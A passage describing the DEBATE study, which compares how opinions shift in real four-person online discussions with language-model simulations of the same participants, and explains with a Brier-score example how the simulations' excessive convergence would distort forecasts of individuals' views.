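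Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated discussion in *DEBATE*. They put 2,832 Americans into 708 groups of four and gave each group one topic. Participants privately rated their agreement with a statement, had a short online conversation with each of the other three members, and then privately rated their agreement again. The researchers then used seven language models to simulate the same people, starting from their demographic details, initial opinions and first posts.

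Without further training, the simulated groups converged much more strongly than the human ones. Training the models on human discussions brought them closer to human behaviour, but opinions still changed differently in the simulated groups. Excessive convergence would make endorsement forecasts less accurate. Suppose that a lone dissenter in a group of four has a 70% chance of keeping her view, but gives it up in nine out of ten simulated discussions. A forecaster who relied on the simulations would give her a 10% chance of keeping it. That forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.57, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 70%.

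The discussions in DEBATE lasted only minutes, so they are a weaker form of reflection than a deliberative poll. But some of the statements are much closer to moral verdicts, including "Euthanasia can be justified." Because the data contain each person's private rating before and after discussion, researchers could score forecasts of individuals' ratings against two baselines, persistence and movement toward the group mean.
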